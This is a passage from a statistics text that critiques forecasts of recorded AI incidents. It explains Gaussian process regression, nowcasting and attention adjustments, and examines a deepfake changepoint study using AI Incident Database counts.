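This is the usual hinge model, with a growth factor of eᵇ up to 2021 and e^(b+c) afterward. The team gave recent years more weight so that the model could respond to a speed-up, but this makes the fit depend on very little data. If each year counted half as much as the next, even a long series would carry only as much information as about three equally weighted years.

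A second model divided each total among seven kinds of harm. It estimated how their shares changed over time and gave extra weight to kinds whose share had recently risen sharply. The team blended these estimates with historical shares and with equal shares for all seven. The team then ran many simulations with randomly varied growth, totals and shares, and used the range containing 90 percent of the outcomes as its interval.

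The median forecast was 302 incidents for 2025, 438 for 2026 and 1,902 for 2030, growth of about 45 percent a year. The 90 percent interval for 2030 was roughly 1,250 to 2,500.

The team tested the model by using it to predict each year from 2022 to 2024 with data from earlier years only. They compared it with a simple baseline, the average of the previous three years scaled up by recent growth. The baseline's 2022 error in the table is derived from its overall average error.

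| Year | Recorded | Model | Model's error | Baseline | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | 7 | | about 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 29 | 128 | 21 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 11 | 160 | 55 |
| Mean absolute error | | | 15.7 | | 26.4 |

The model's average error is lower than the baseline's, but its error is higher in two of the three years, so its advantage comes entirely from 2024. The baseline is also easy to beat when incidents are growing, because a three-year average reflects the level two years before the forecast year, and scaling it by one year's growth still leaves it a year behind. A better simple rule is to assume that the previous year's growth rate repeats. For 2024, that gives 149 × 149/98 = 227, an error of 12, almost the same as the model's 11.

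Even the model's record in these three years overstates how well it forecasts, because the team designed the model after seeing them. The team added the hinge because it had noticed a marked increase in incidents from about 2021. Someone forecasting 2022 at the end of 2021 would have had no reason to put a hinge there. They also couldn't have estimated the new slope, because the hinge term is zero in every year up to 2021. The test for 2023 had one year of data on the new slope, and the test for 2024 had two. The estimated slope may also be too steep. The AIID took in unusually few reports in 2022, apparently for reasons unrelated to AI, and if that lowered the 2022 total, later growth looks faster than it was.

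The intervals have a similar problem, because the team used the same three years to choose their width and to judge it. The team adjusted a setting that controls the width until the intervals covered the recorded totals. At about 0.60, the interval for 2023 missed the total. At 0.686, all three years fell inside, and the team called the intervals well calibrated. Even in a fair test, covering all three totals would be weak evidence of calibration, since intervals that truly cover only 60 percent of outcomes will cover three out of three more than a fifth of the time.

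The backtest also covered only one year ahead, while the headline forecast is for 2030. The backtest intervals were on average 1.68 times as wide as the total, if that is what "relative width" means, but the 2030 interval is only 0.66 times as wide as its median. Relative uncertainty should grow as a forecast reaches further ahead, so the 2030 interval looks much too narrow.

The team partly assumed the growth it forecast. A Poisson regression with a rising slope extends exponential growth indefinitely, and the team added steps that smoothed out dips in the total and kept categories from declining over time. The lower end of the forecast range, a sixfold rise, is therefore poor evidence that a smaller rise or a fall is unlikely. The team acknowledges that it forecasts recorded incidents and that growth would probably level off once AI is fully adopted.

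The reported 6- to 11-fold rise also uses the wrong base. The team divided the 2030 interval by 215, which it describes as the figure for 2025, but in its own table 215 is the total for 2024 and the forecast for 2025 is 302. Dividing by 302 gives a rise of about 4- to 8-fold, with a median of 6.3.

The forecasts for each kind of harm deserve even less confidence. Socioeconomic and environmental harms jump from 4 recorded incidents in 2024 to 20 forecast for 2025, while malicious use, the largest category, falls from 83 to 76. Blending with equal shares probably explains much of this, because it pulls small categories up and large ones down. Measured from the recorded totals for 2024, AI system safety failures have the slowest forecast growth of the seven categories, about fivefold by 2030. The team nevertheless named them among the fastest growing and urged policymakers to prioritize them.

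In a first outside test, the model's forecast of 302 incidents for 2025 was 17 percent below the 362 that Stanford HAI later reported. Part of the gap comes from differences between copies of the database, since the team's copy had 215 incidents for 2024 and the AI Index had 233. Scaling the forecast up in proportion gives 327, which is 10 percent too low. Scaling it to The National's 2024 count of 265 gives 372, which is 3 percent too high. The model therefore did reasonably well one year ahead, but the size of its error depends on which copy of the database is used.

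The forecast for 2025 also benefited from incidents already recorded that year, which the team used to adjust it. The team had switched off this adjustment in the backtest. Simply doubling the 163 incidents that The National counted for 2025 by July 2 gives 326, which would have been about as accurate.

The forecast of 438 for 2026 will be a better test. From February 1 to September 19, the AI Incident Database gained 336 new IDs, a pace of about 530 a year. But many of those IDs are for events from earlier years, and the database will keep adding 2026 incidents well into 2027. The yearly total would have to grow by 39 percent annually for five years to rise from the 362 recorded for 2025 to 1,902 in 2030.

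## Gaussian process regression and maps of uncertainty

Poisson regression requires the analyst to choose the shape of a trend in advance, such as a straight line with a hinge at 2021. *Gaussian process regression* makes a weaker assumption, that nearby points have similar values. If a database recorded many fraud cases in March, it probably recorded many in April too, but the March count is of little use for predicting the count five years later. The method uses this assumption to fit a smooth curve and estimate the uncertainty at every point, including points with no data.

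Mapmakers have long used the method. The textbook chapter *Gaussian Process Regression* notes that geostatisticians, who estimate things like the ore content of the ground between boreholes, call it kriging. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a guide to making maps from Earth observation data, treats it as the principled baseline for spatial prediction with uncertainty estimates. An analyst can apply the same method to dates, types of harm or test questions instead of locations.

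### What the analyst has to specify

The *prior mean* is the value the analyst expects where there are no data. The *kernel* is a function that gives the covariance between the curve's values at any two points, and so determines how similar they should be. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

Here s² is the prior variance, which sets how far the curve tends to stray from the prior mean. The *length scale* ℓ sets how quickly the correlation between points on the curve falls with distance. The correlation is 0.61 for points one length scale apart, 0.14 at two length scales and 0.01 at three. The analyst also needs a *noise variance* σ², which sets how much single observations scatter around the curve.

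The name comes from a further assumption, that the curve's values at any set of points jointly follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. This makes the calculation simple, because there is a standard formula for updating one part of a normal distribution after observing another. In the notation of *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), with a prior mean m added, the results for a new point x∗ are:

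posterior mean = m + k∗ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − m)

posterior variance = k(x∗, x∗) − k∗ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k∗

The vector y holds the observations, and K is a table of kernel values between every pair of observed points. The vector k∗ holds the kernel values between the new point and each observed point, and I is the identity matrix, used to add the noise variance to the diagonal of K. The posterior mean is the prior mean plus a weighted sum of the observations' deviations from it. The posterior variance is the prior variance minus a term for how much the observations reduce uncertainty about the new point.

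Both formulas describe the underlying curve. To predict a new observation, which will have its own noise, the analyst adds σ² to the variance. An interval for next month's incident rate is therefore narrower than one for next month's count.

### One observation, worked by hand

Suppose the prior mean is 0, the prior variance 1, the length scale 24 months and the noise variance 0.25, and there is a single observation with a value of 2. The scale could be the logarithm of an incident rate relative to its usual level, so that 0 means the usual rate and 2 means about 7.4 times as many incidents. With one observation the matrices shrink to single numbers:

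posterior mean = 2k / 1.25

posterior variance = 1 − k² / 1.25

where k is the kernel value at the chosen distance from the observation.

| Months from the observation | k | Posterior mean | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.45 | 0.72 to 2.48 |
| 24 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.84 | −0.68 to 2.62 |
| 48 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.99 | −1.73 to 2.16 |

Even in the month of the observation, the estimate is 1.60 rather than 2, because the method treats a fifth of the deviation as noise. After 48 months, the estimate has almost returned to the prior mean and the standard deviation to its prior value of 1, so the forecast is nearly what the analyst would have given with no data.

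The result depends heavily on the length scale. With a length scale of 12 months, the estimate after 24 months would be 0.22 instead of 0.97. With a length scale of 48 months, it would be 1.41, and the standard deviation would fall from 0.84 to 0.61. Analysts usually let software pick the settings that make the observed data most probable. This probability, called the *marginal likelihood*, rises with a closer fit but falls when the kernel is flexible enough to fit almost anything. When data are sparse, very different settings can have about the same marginal likelihood, such as those that give a wiggly curve with little noise and those that give a smooth curve with a lot of noise.

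*From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* describes the predictions of Gaussian process regression as exact and calibrated, even at unobserved locations. That is true if the kernel and noise settings are right. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* points out that the choice of kernel controls the uncertainty outside the range of the data, which is where a forecast lies.

### Why the values do not change the uncertainty

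The observed values y do not appear in the variance formula. If the observation above had been −1 instead of 2, the three estimates would have been −0.80, −0.49 and −0.11, with the same three standard deviations.

With fixed settings, the method gives the same uncertainty whether observations agree or conflict. Suppose there are two observations for the same month. If both are 2, the estimate for that month is 1.78. If one is 2 and the other −2, the estimate is 0. The standard deviation is 0.33 in both cases, even though the second pair of observations disagree. The method treats the gap as chance because the analyst fixed the noise variance at 0.25 beforehand. An analyst who estimated the noise from the data would get a larger variance and a wider interval, so the observed values can affect the uncertainty indirectly, through the settings.

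*Informative Path Planning with Guaranteed Estimation Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the posterior variance depends only on the measurement locations and the model's settings, which makes it useful for planning. Someone who can choose where to measure can work out how much a measurement will reduce the uncertainty before taking it.

For incident records, the same property is a weakness. If newspapers start covering a larger share of fraud cases, the counts and the estimate both rise, but the standard deviation doesn't change if the model's settings are fixed. The standard deviation depends on how many observations lie nearby and how noisy the analyst assumes they are, so it doesn't account for a change in capture probability.

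### Replacing Gaussian noise with a count model

Gaussian noise suits incident counts badly, for the same reasons that favor Poisson regression over a straight-line fit. The usual remedy is to keep the Poisson regression but replace its straight line with a Gaussian process:

log μₜ = fₜ

Here μₜ is the expected count for month t, and f is the smooth curve. Exposure offsets and the negative binomial distribution work as they do in ordinary count regression.

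The formulas above no longer give the exact answer when the data are counts. The textbook chapter *gaussian processes* explains that exact calculation is possible when observations are exact or have additive Gaussian noise. With counts, software has to approximate the posterior distribution, for example by fitting a bell curve around its peak or by drawing many simulated curves.

In a count model, the observed values do affect the uncertainty. Suppose the logarithm of the monthly rate has a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, so that one incident a month is typical. The table shows the bell-curve approximation after one month of data.

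| Incidents recorded | Estimated monthly rate | Standard deviation of the log rate | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.12 to 2.7 |
| 7 | 5.3 | 0.40 | 2.4 to 11.6 |

The log rate is twice as uncertain in a month with no incidents as in a month with seven, because chance variation is larger relative to a low rate. This makes growth rates especially hard to estimate for rare harms.

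### Three forecasts of deepfake incidents

Abraham and colleagues used Gaussian process regression as one of three ways to forecast deepfake incidents in the AIID over 12 months. Their data were the deepfake counts from the previous section, which end in September 2025, with the last few months adjusted upward for late reports. The second method, ARIMA, models month-to-month changes, and its forecast levels off near a weighted average of recent counts. The third, Prophet, is a forecasting tool from Facebook that extends the latest trend.

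| Method | Forecast incidents per month | 95% interval | Implied future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 2.6 | 0 to 6 | Decline |
| ARIMA | 8.8 | 5 to 12 | Plateau |
| Prophet | 16.4 | 12 to 21 | Continued growth |

The Gaussian process predicted a fall of about 80 percent from the average of 13.2 deepfake incidents a month that the database recorded from February to September 2025. The researchers attribute the predicted fall to the method's return to its prior mean, and warn that this tendency makes the method less reliable over long horizons.

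The prior mean was probably either zero or the average of the data. These are the two built-in options listed in *Gaussian Processes*, the documentation for scikit-learn, a popular software library whose kernel names match those the researchers give. The average over all 103 months is only 2.9 incidents a month, because the series begins with five years with hardly any incidents. A curve that returns to either value implies that the recent level is a temporary departure from those quiet years. Nothing in the data supports that interpretation over the alternative, that cheap face-swapping tools have permanently raised the normal level.

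Return to the mean is probably not the whole explanation, though. The fitted length scale was about 24 months, so a single high month still has 88 percent of its original influence a year later. A squared-exponential curve also continues its final slope past the end of the data before returning to the prior mean. If the fitted curve stood at 13.2 and was falling by 0.85 a month, it would drop to just under 3 within a year. Much of the predicted drop may therefore come from extending a dip in the last few months of data.

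The Gaussian process also seems to have allowed negative counts. An interval centered on 2.6 with an upper end of 6 should have a lower end of about −0.8, so the researchers or their software presumably cut it off at zero.

The intervals for the Gaussian process and Prophet do not overlap. Each is a 95 percent interval only if its method's assumptions hold, and neither accounts for the possibility that the wrong method was chosen. The paper reports the spread of the forecasts as 46.7 percent of the highest one, but the figures in its own table give 84 percent. The average of the three forecasts is 9.3 a month, but it would be 12.6 without the Gaussian process.

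More recent entries in the AIID allow a rough check. From November 2025 to mid-September 2026, the database gained about 42 incident IDs a month. In MIT's *incident timeline*, an interactive chart of AIID incidents, half the incidents involve generated video, voices or images. If the same share applies to the new IDs, the database was adding about 21 such incidents a month, at the top of Prophet's interval. Many of the new IDs concern older events, and not all incidents involving generated media are deepfakes, so the figure for the forecast period could be well below 21. But the low forecast of 2.6 was almost certainly wrong, because deepfakes would have to make up only about 6 percent of new IDs for it to be right.

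An analyst can prevent this collapse by choosing a different prior mean, such as the line from a Poisson regression. The Gaussian process then models departures from that line, and the long-run forecast returns to exponential growth instead of to zero. This forecast may be more plausible, but the data support it no better, because a few length scales past the last observation it is just the prior mean the analyst chose.

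### From a curve to a surface

The same formulas work when each point has several coordinates, such as a month and a type of harm; only the kernel changes. *Featuremetric benchmarking* (Proctor, Tran and colleagues, 2025), a study of quantum computers, used a squared-exponential kernel with a separate length scale for each dimension. Two points are then similar only if they are close in every dimension that matters.

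Months have a natural order, but types of harm do not. For these the analyst can multiply the kernel for time by a table of correlations between types:

covariance of two cells = kernel value for their months × correlation between their types

The correlation between regions might be better based on shared language than on physical distance, since regions with the same language often share newspapers and software.

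A brief search found no published uncertainty map of AI incidents, so the one below is an invented illustration. It uses the same settings as the worked example. The only two observations, both in month 0, are a value of 2 for voice-cloning scams and 0 for injuries by warehouse robots. The assumed correlation is 0.6 between voice-cloning and fake-video scams, and 0 between robot injuries and either type of scam.

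| Type of harm | Estimate, month 0 | Estimate, month 24 | Estimate, month 48 | SD, month 0 | SD, month 24 | SD, month 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-cloning scams | 1.60 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Fake-video scams | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Robot injuries | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

The left half of the table is the estimate map, and the right half is the uncertainty map. On a screen, each would be a grid of colored cells.

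This example has no observations of fake-video scams. Their estimate of 0.96 in month 0 comes entirely from voice-cloning scams, and is the assumed correlation of 0.6 times the voice-cloning estimate of 1.60. Borrowing data this way helps when a type of harm has few records of its own, but it is harmful if the assumed correlation is wrong. If the two kinds of scam are unrelated, the 0.96 is an artifact and the standard deviation should be 1 instead of 0.84. Estimating the correlation from past counts does not fully solve the problem, because a wave of press interest in deepfakes would raise both counts together even if the underlying harms were unrelated.

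The row for robot injuries shows why the two maps belong side by side. All three estimates are zero, so they would have the same color on the estimate map. The zero in month 0 comes mostly from an observation, while the zero in month 48 is the prior mean, and only the uncertainty map shows this difference. A cell whose standard deviation is close to the prior value of 1 is based on almost no data, whatever its color on the estimate map, and a careful mapmaker would fade it or leave it blank.

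An uncertainty map does not directly show the uncertainty of a trend. For voice-cloning scams, the estimate falls by 0.63 between month 0 and month 24. Treating the errors in the two months as independent gives this change a standard deviation of 0.95. The correct figure is 0.81, because the errors are correlated. If the true value is above the estimate in month 0, it is probably above it in month 24 too. A map of growth therefore requires calculating the change and its uncertainty for each type of harm.

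### Empty cells that look like zeros

The hardest decision in mapping incident data is how to treat a cell with no incidents. By default, the model treats it as an observed count of zero, which lowers the uncertainty.

A region whose newspapers the editors never read would have zero recorded incidents every month. With the settings above, twelve zeros in a row would bring the standard deviation down to about 0.14 in the middle of the year, lower than anywhere in the illustration. The map would show the region as safe and well measured, even though nobody had looked for incidents there.

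An analyst who knew where the editors had searched could mark the other cells as missing. The cells for Kosovo, for instance, should have counted mostly as missing before Atherton searched the Kosovo press. But an incident database doesn't necessarily record unsuccessful searches, and without that record the analyst has to guess which zeros are real.

The published displays of AI incidents avoid the problem because they don't estimate anything. MIT's chart shows incidents by year, and users can filter them by type of harm, severity and other labels. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page lists a spatial view that places incidents with similar report texts close together. This view helps people find related cases, but its distances measure similarity of wording, so a dense cluster may reflect either a popular news story or a common harm.

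### Capability maps with chosen tests

*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) comes closer to an uncertainty map for AI capabilities. It used OpenAI's o4-mini to divide mathematics into 78 skills and write 8,529 problems to test them, about 109 per skill. A text encoder converted each skill's description into 512 numbers, and another program reduced these to two coordinates, so that skills with similar descriptions lie close together on a plane. A Gaussian process then fitted a surface over this plane to the scores of another OpenAI model, o3-mini.

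The noise here comes from the limited number of questions, so the analyst can calculate its size in advance. With 109 questions, a score has a standard error of up to about 5 percentage points. Errors in the problems themselves seem to be a smaller concern. The researchers checked 180 of the generated problems by hand. The automatic check had approved 159 of these, and only one of the 159 had a wrong solution.

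The researchers wanted to reduce the amount of testing. They set aside half of the skills to check predictions, started the Gaussian process with two skills picked at random, and used a rule to choose which of the rest to test next. They compared two rules, choosing the skill with the largest posterior variance and choosing the skill whose result would most reduce the average variance across the untested skills. Prediction errors fell at a similar rate under both, but the average standard deviation fell faster under the second.

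The second finding is weak evidence for the rule, because the rule chooses tests to lower the variance, and for given settings the variance falls whatever the scores are. The prediction errors are better evidence because they depend on real scores, and they show no clear advantage for either rule.

The approach also assumes that skills with similar descriptions have similar scores. Afkanpour and colleagues show that descriptions from the same area of mathematics cluster together, and they cite other work finding that models perform similarly on related skills. The clustering shows only that the descriptions are alike. A model might do well on one kind of integral and badly on a similarly described one, and a smooth surface would hide the difference.

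The quantum computing study is a more thorough check, because the researchers measured nearly the whole surface before testing whether a few points could reproduce it. A quantum program, or circuit, has a width (the number of quantum bits, or qubits, it uses) and a depth (the number of layers of operations). Wider and deeper circuits fail more often. Proctor and colleagues tested about 150 combinations of width and depth on a 27-qubit IBM machine. For each combination, they ran 20 random circuits 1,024 times each.

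They then trained a Gaussian process on a random part of the grid and compared its predictions with the measured success rates in the rest. Training on half the grid, about 75 combinations, gave an average error of around 3 percentage points. Training on only 20 percent, about 30 combinations, still produced a map that resembled the measured one. Predictions were more accurate between tested points than beyond them. Average errors do not show whether the method's intervals were the right width.

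Width and depth were not always enough to predict a circuit's success rate. On another IBM machine, circuits with a width of 14 and a depth of 64 succeeded 51 percent of the time if they had no operations linking two qubits, but only 19 and 7 percent of the time at the two higher densities of these operations tested. A map of width and depth alone would combine these three rates in one cell. An incident map by month and type of harm has the same limitation if, for example, a harm is becoming more common in one country and rarer in another.

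A full grid requires many more tests with each added coordinate. For a third experiment, on a machine made by IonQ, the researchers instead chose 256 combinations of three features using a *Sobol sequence*, a list of points that fills a space more evenly than random choice does. This leaves fewer large gaps, so the Gaussian process has to extrapolate less. They also suggest using the model to choose each new test where it would be most informative, much as Afkanpour and colleagues did.

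Nobody can choose where the next AI incident will be reported, and outsiders can't choose which benchmark results a developer publishes, so a similar check could establish less here. An analyst could hide half of the recorded cells and predict them with little error, but the hidden cells would have passed the same filters as the rest. Sometimes the chance of observing a value depends on the value itself. Statisticians call this *preferential sampling*, and under it the formulas in this section can give wrong predictions with low uncertainty for everything that went unobserved. If the quantum researchers had published only the combinations with success rates above 50 percent, a random half of those would probably still have predicted the other half well, but the map would have been far too optimistic about the circuits left out.

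## Correcting for late reports and changing media attention

Analysts can measure, at least roughly, two of the many factors that affect an event's chance of reaching a database, and each has a standard correction. The first is delay, since a recent event may be missing because its reports have not arrived yet. The second is attention, since an event of any age is more likely to be included if the press and the public are interested in that kind of harm.

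### Estimating what is still on its way

Incident counts for the latest months are usually too low because some reports arrive late, so a plot of the newest data may show a decline that isn't real. *Nowcasting* estimates what a recent count will be once the late reports are in.

The analyst starts with incidents old enough for nearly all their reports to have arrived, and measures how long each one took to enter the database. These delays give the share of incidents that the database normally holds after one month, two months and so on. The last step is a division:

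estimated final count = count so far / share normally recorded by now

Suppose a database holds 8 incidents from last month, and it normally has 20 percent of a month's incidents by this stage. The estimated total for the month is 8/0.20 = 40 incidents. The table shows the same month over time, using invented percentages for the share of incidents recorded at each stage.

| Age of the month | Share normally recorded | Recorded so far | Estimate | Estimate with one more record | 95% interval |
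|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 20% | 8 | 40 | 45 | 17 to 79 |
| 3 months | 50% | 20 | 40 | 42 | 24 to 62 |
| 6 months | 80% | 32 | 40 | 41 | 27 to 56 |
| 12 months | 95% | 38 | 40 | 41 | 28 to 55 |

The early estimate is unstable because each record counts as five incidents, so a single record that is there by chance raises the estimate by five. The intervals treat the counts as Poisson and the shares as exact, so the real uncertainty is greater. If the database had 15 percent of the month's incidents, the correct estimate would be 53, and if it had 30 percent, 27. A month with no records yet gets an estimate of zero whatever the share.

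The method also assumes that delays stay the same. If a new editor speeds up the work and the database now holds 40 percent of incidents after a month, the same 40 incidents produce 16 early records, and dividing by the old 20 percent gives an estimate of 80. A one-time search for old cases, like Atherton's search of the Kosovo press, adds long delays to the data, so later nowcasts will be too high unless editors keep making such searches. If the analyst includes recent incidents in the delay data, delays look shorter than they are and the correction is too small, because an incident from last month can't yet have a delay of six months.

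Delays can be measured only for events that are eventually reported, so the 20 percent is a share of the incidents that will reach the database, not of all harmful events. If 1,000 harmful events happened last month and only 40 will ever reach the database, a perfect nowcast is 40. Mengesha and colleagues argue that underreporting is so widespread that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. Nowcasting can make the counts for recent months as complete as those for older months, but not more complete.

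For the same reason, nowcasting cannot correct for journalists losing interest. If they cover half as many incidents, the database will have 4 incidents after a month instead of 8. The nowcast will be 20 instead of 40, and harm will appear to have halved.

### Adjusting for attention

To adjust for attention, analysts usually add a measure of it to a count regression:

log μₜ = a + bt + c × attentionₜ

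If attention is measured in standard deviations, each additional standard deviation multiplies the expected count by eᶜ, the *rate ratio*. Suppose the rate ratio is 2, and a month with 20 incidents had search interest one standard deviation above average. Its adjusted count is 20 / 2 = 10. The slope b describes growth at a constant level of attention.

Search interest is easy to obtain from Google Trends, but it measures public curiosity, not the efforts of the journalists and editors who supply the database. News volume is closer to what the analyst needs. The AIID once intended the number of reports attached to each incident as a measure of interest, but Richards and colleagues found that it does not work as one, because a single prolific submitter often adds many of an incident's reports. One submitter told them they stop searching when new articles add nothing of interest or when they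 run out of time.

Another approach is to express incidents as a share of AI news. AIM's charts can show incidents and hazards as a percentage of all AI events. AIM gained about 28 entries a day between the copy with entries up to November 10, 2026, and an OECD copy with an entry dated December 1. That is roughly 3 percent of the AI events the OECD analyzes. The share of incidents has fallen according to the monitor's front page, but was stable according to an OECD presentation. Either would mean that AI news has grown at least as fast as AI incidents.

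Dividing incident counts by the amount of AI news is equivalent to a regression that forces recorded incidents to double when AI news doubles, which is a strong assumption. If doubling AI news raises recorded incidents by only 40 percent, then when news doubles and harm stays constant, the ratio of incidents to news falls by 30 percent and AI seems to have become safer. A regression can instead estimate this relationship, if attention varies enough for reasons unrelated to harm.

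*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* reports each theme as a share of all incident coverage, which removes any change in press interest that affects all themes equally. But the shares add up to 100 percent, so growth in one theme can lower another's share. If a database has 100 deepfake and 100 privacy incidents one year, and deepfake incidents triple the next while privacy incidents stay the same, the privacy share falls from 50 to 25 percent.

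### When harm causes the attention

Media attention can increase reporting, but serious harm also attracts attention. The table shows two explanations for the same rise in reports in an invented database.

| | Before | After, if attention raised capture | After, if harm raised attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search interest | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Harmful events | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Capture probability | 10% | 20% | 10% |
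| Recorded incidents | 10 | 20 | 20 |

The analyst sees only search interest and recorded incidents, which are identical in the last two columns. Attributing the whole increase to attention is correct in one case and misses a real doubling of harm in the other. More months of the same kind of data would not help tell the two cases apart.

There is direct evidence that recorded deepfake incidents generate press coverage, and this coverage in turn influences which incidents are recorded. An AIID blog post in early 2026 called deepfake-enabled fraud a default business model. Abraham and colleagues recount that four days later the Guardian reported a "study" finding such fraud on an industrial scale. In its next roundup, the AI Incident Database (2026) mentioned the Guardian's article and explained that deepfake scams are prominent in its intake because they are prominent in the news.

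Timing could help separate the two effects. If searches rise before harmful events do, the harm did not cause the searches. But news of a deepfake often appears within a day, so monthly data often can't show which came first. Changes in attention that have nothing to do with harm are more useful. A popular film about deepfakes would raise interest without creating victims, and an election or a war might push deepfake stories out of the news. Without such an event, an analyst can report growth both with and without the adjustment. The true figure may lie between the two if nothing else distorts the counts.

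### Deepfake incidents from 2017 to 2025

Abraham and colleagues used both corrections in a study of 296 deepfake incidents, with 1,114 reports, from March 2017 to September 2025. Deepfakes make up a large part of the AIID. Booth reports that since 2023, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those involving self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined.

For incidents after 2021, the median delay between incident and report was one day and the mean was 17 days. Reports of 97.7 percent of these incidents appeared within four months, so the researchers adjusted only the last four months of the series, multiplying the latest month's count by up to five. Five is surprisingly high, given that they copied the database on October 13, 2025. With a median delay of one day, well over half of September's incidents should already have had a report by then, so the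 right multiplier would be below two.

A larger problem is that these delays probably leave out the time the AIID takes to add an incident after an article appears. If the AIID added incidents as quickly as articles are published, its total for 2024 should have been nearly complete early in 2025, yet totals in different copies of the database range from 215 to 265. The AIID may add deepfakes faster than other incidents, but a correction based on publication dates can easily miss much of the backlog.

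Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers used the popularity of the software as a measure of exposure. They counted the *stars* on eight leading face-swapping and voice-cloning projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users give stars to projects they like or want to find again. The researchers halved a star's weight every 24 months to allow for tools becoming obsolete, then rescaled the index to run from 10 to 100.

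For attention they used worldwide Google searches for "deepfake," on a scale from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 24.3. They put everything into a negative binomial regression:

log μₜ = a + b₁t + b₂t² + c × attentionₜ + log(exposureₜ)

The squared term lets growth speed up or slow down. The estimate of c was 0.633, a rate ratio of 1.88, so one standard deviation more search interest was associated with 88 percent more incidents at the same date and level of exposure. The p-value was 0.121, and the standard error implies a 95 percent interval for the rate ratio of about 0.85 to 4.2. A month with 20 incidents and search interest one standard deviation above average would have an adjusted count of 11, with a range of 5 to 24 across the interval.

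This is weak evidence about the size of the effect and no reason to think attention doesn't matter. The p-value also depends on α, the setting for extra variation, which the researchers set too high for the data. Shrinking the standard error to match the actual variation would lower the p-value to about 0.025.

### How the break in March 2022 was found

The researchers next compared each month's count y with the count μ̂ that the regression predicted:

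excess riskₜ = log yₜ − log μ̂ₜ

A positive value means more incidents than the model predicted. They used PELT to search this series for *changepoints*, dates at which its level shifts. PELT divides the series into segments, sums the squared distances of the values from their segment's average, adds a penalty for each break, and picks the division with the lowest total. For the values 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, a single segment has an average of 1 and a total of 6. A break in the middle reduces the squared distances to zero, leaving only the penalty, so PELT includes the break if the penalty is 3 but not if it is 7.

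| Period | Months | Incidents per month | Average excess risk, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017–June 2020 | 40 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| July 2020–February 2022 | 20 | 0.3 | −0.83 |
| March 2022–September 2025 | 43 | 6.5 | +0.43 |

The raw counts did not surge until 2023, but Abraham and colleagues conclude that the underlying risk had shifted a year earlier and that deepfakes then became "endemic," a lasting problem at a raised level. Their conference abstract describes 43 consecutive months of raised risk with no return to the earlier regime.

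Recorded incidents clearly increased. The figures imply about 14 incidents in the first 60 months and about 280 in the next 43, a 28-fold rise in the monthly rate. At the estimated rate ratio, an increase in search interest from zero to the maximum would multiply the count by only about 13. But the upper end of the interval would allow a much larger increase, so attention could still account for much of the rise.

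The evidence for a shift in *risk* in March 2022 is much weaker. The regression already includes an accelerating time trend, so excess risk is a departure from that trend as well as from what tools and attention would predict. A steady worsening of deepfake harm would be counted as part of the trend, not as excess risk. The +0.43 is also relative to the average of the whole series. Standardized values always average zero, so some periods had to be above average.

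Excess risk also cannot be calculated for months without incidents unless zero is replaced with a small number. More than 40 of the first 60 months must have had no incidents, since only about 14 occurred in that period. The choice of number could affect the level of the quiet years, and perhaps the date on which they end, because the logarithm of 0.5 is −0.7 and that of 0.01 is −4.6.

### Whether the break survives other settings

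The choice of α is hard to justify. The data are about 200,000 times as probable when α is 0.5, the best-fitting value, as when it is 1.5, the value the researchers chose. They said they rejected values below 1 because these bring the ratio of actual to assumed variation close to zero. But they report a ratio of 1.85 for the Poisson model, where α is zero, and 0.48 when α is 1.5, so the ratio at 0.5 should fall between the two. The choice may not have affected the results much, since they found the same broad pattern, low early and higher later, at all four values they tried from 0.5 to 2.

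The date of the break is less stable than the pattern.

| Version of the analysis | Main break |
|---|---|
| Main version, three segments | March 2022 |
| Five segments | January 2023 |
| Stars lose half their weight in 6 or 12 months | February 2022 |
| Stars lose half their weight in 24 months | September 2021 |

The last row is puzzling because it uses the same 24-month setting and penalty as the main version. The dates span 16 months, which is not surprising because the AIID has only about ten deepfake incidents from October 2021 through December 2022, and one or two more could easily move the break. Chen and colleagues noted that the AIID's intake was low in 2022, and adjusting for search interest or reporting delays would not correct for that. If the AIID missed deepfakes that year, the true rise may have started earlier, and part of the 2023 surge may be a recovery in intake.

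The five-segment version also undermines the claim of 43 consecutive months of raised risk. It puts excess risk slightly below average until the end of 2022, at +0.69 from January 2023 to January 2025, and back down at +0.05 after that. When the researchers grouped the months by their individual values and recent trends, 30 of the 43 fell into the high-risk groups. Average risk was therefore raised over the 43 months, but risk was not high in every month.

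Abraham and colleagues write that the break in March 2022 coincided with the release of two easy face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but both tools appeared too late to explain it. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates Roop's GitHub page to May 28, 2023, and FaceFusion's to August 17, 2023. Those dates are 14 and 17 months after the supposed break, and later than every date in the table. The tools could have contributed to the surge in raw counts in 2023, and Abraham and colleagues credit Roop with a "viral explosion" that year in their appendix.

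The study also compares excess risk in the three months before and the three months after various policies. It finds a sharp fall after TikTok updated its rules in August 2020 (p = 0.002) but no clear fall after later laws and international agreements. It concludes that action by platforms can work where broader measures fail. But the AIID was recording only 0.2 or 0.3 deepfake incidents a month in 2020, so the six months around TikTok's update would normally contain one or two, which is too few for any statistical test to show that the policy worked.

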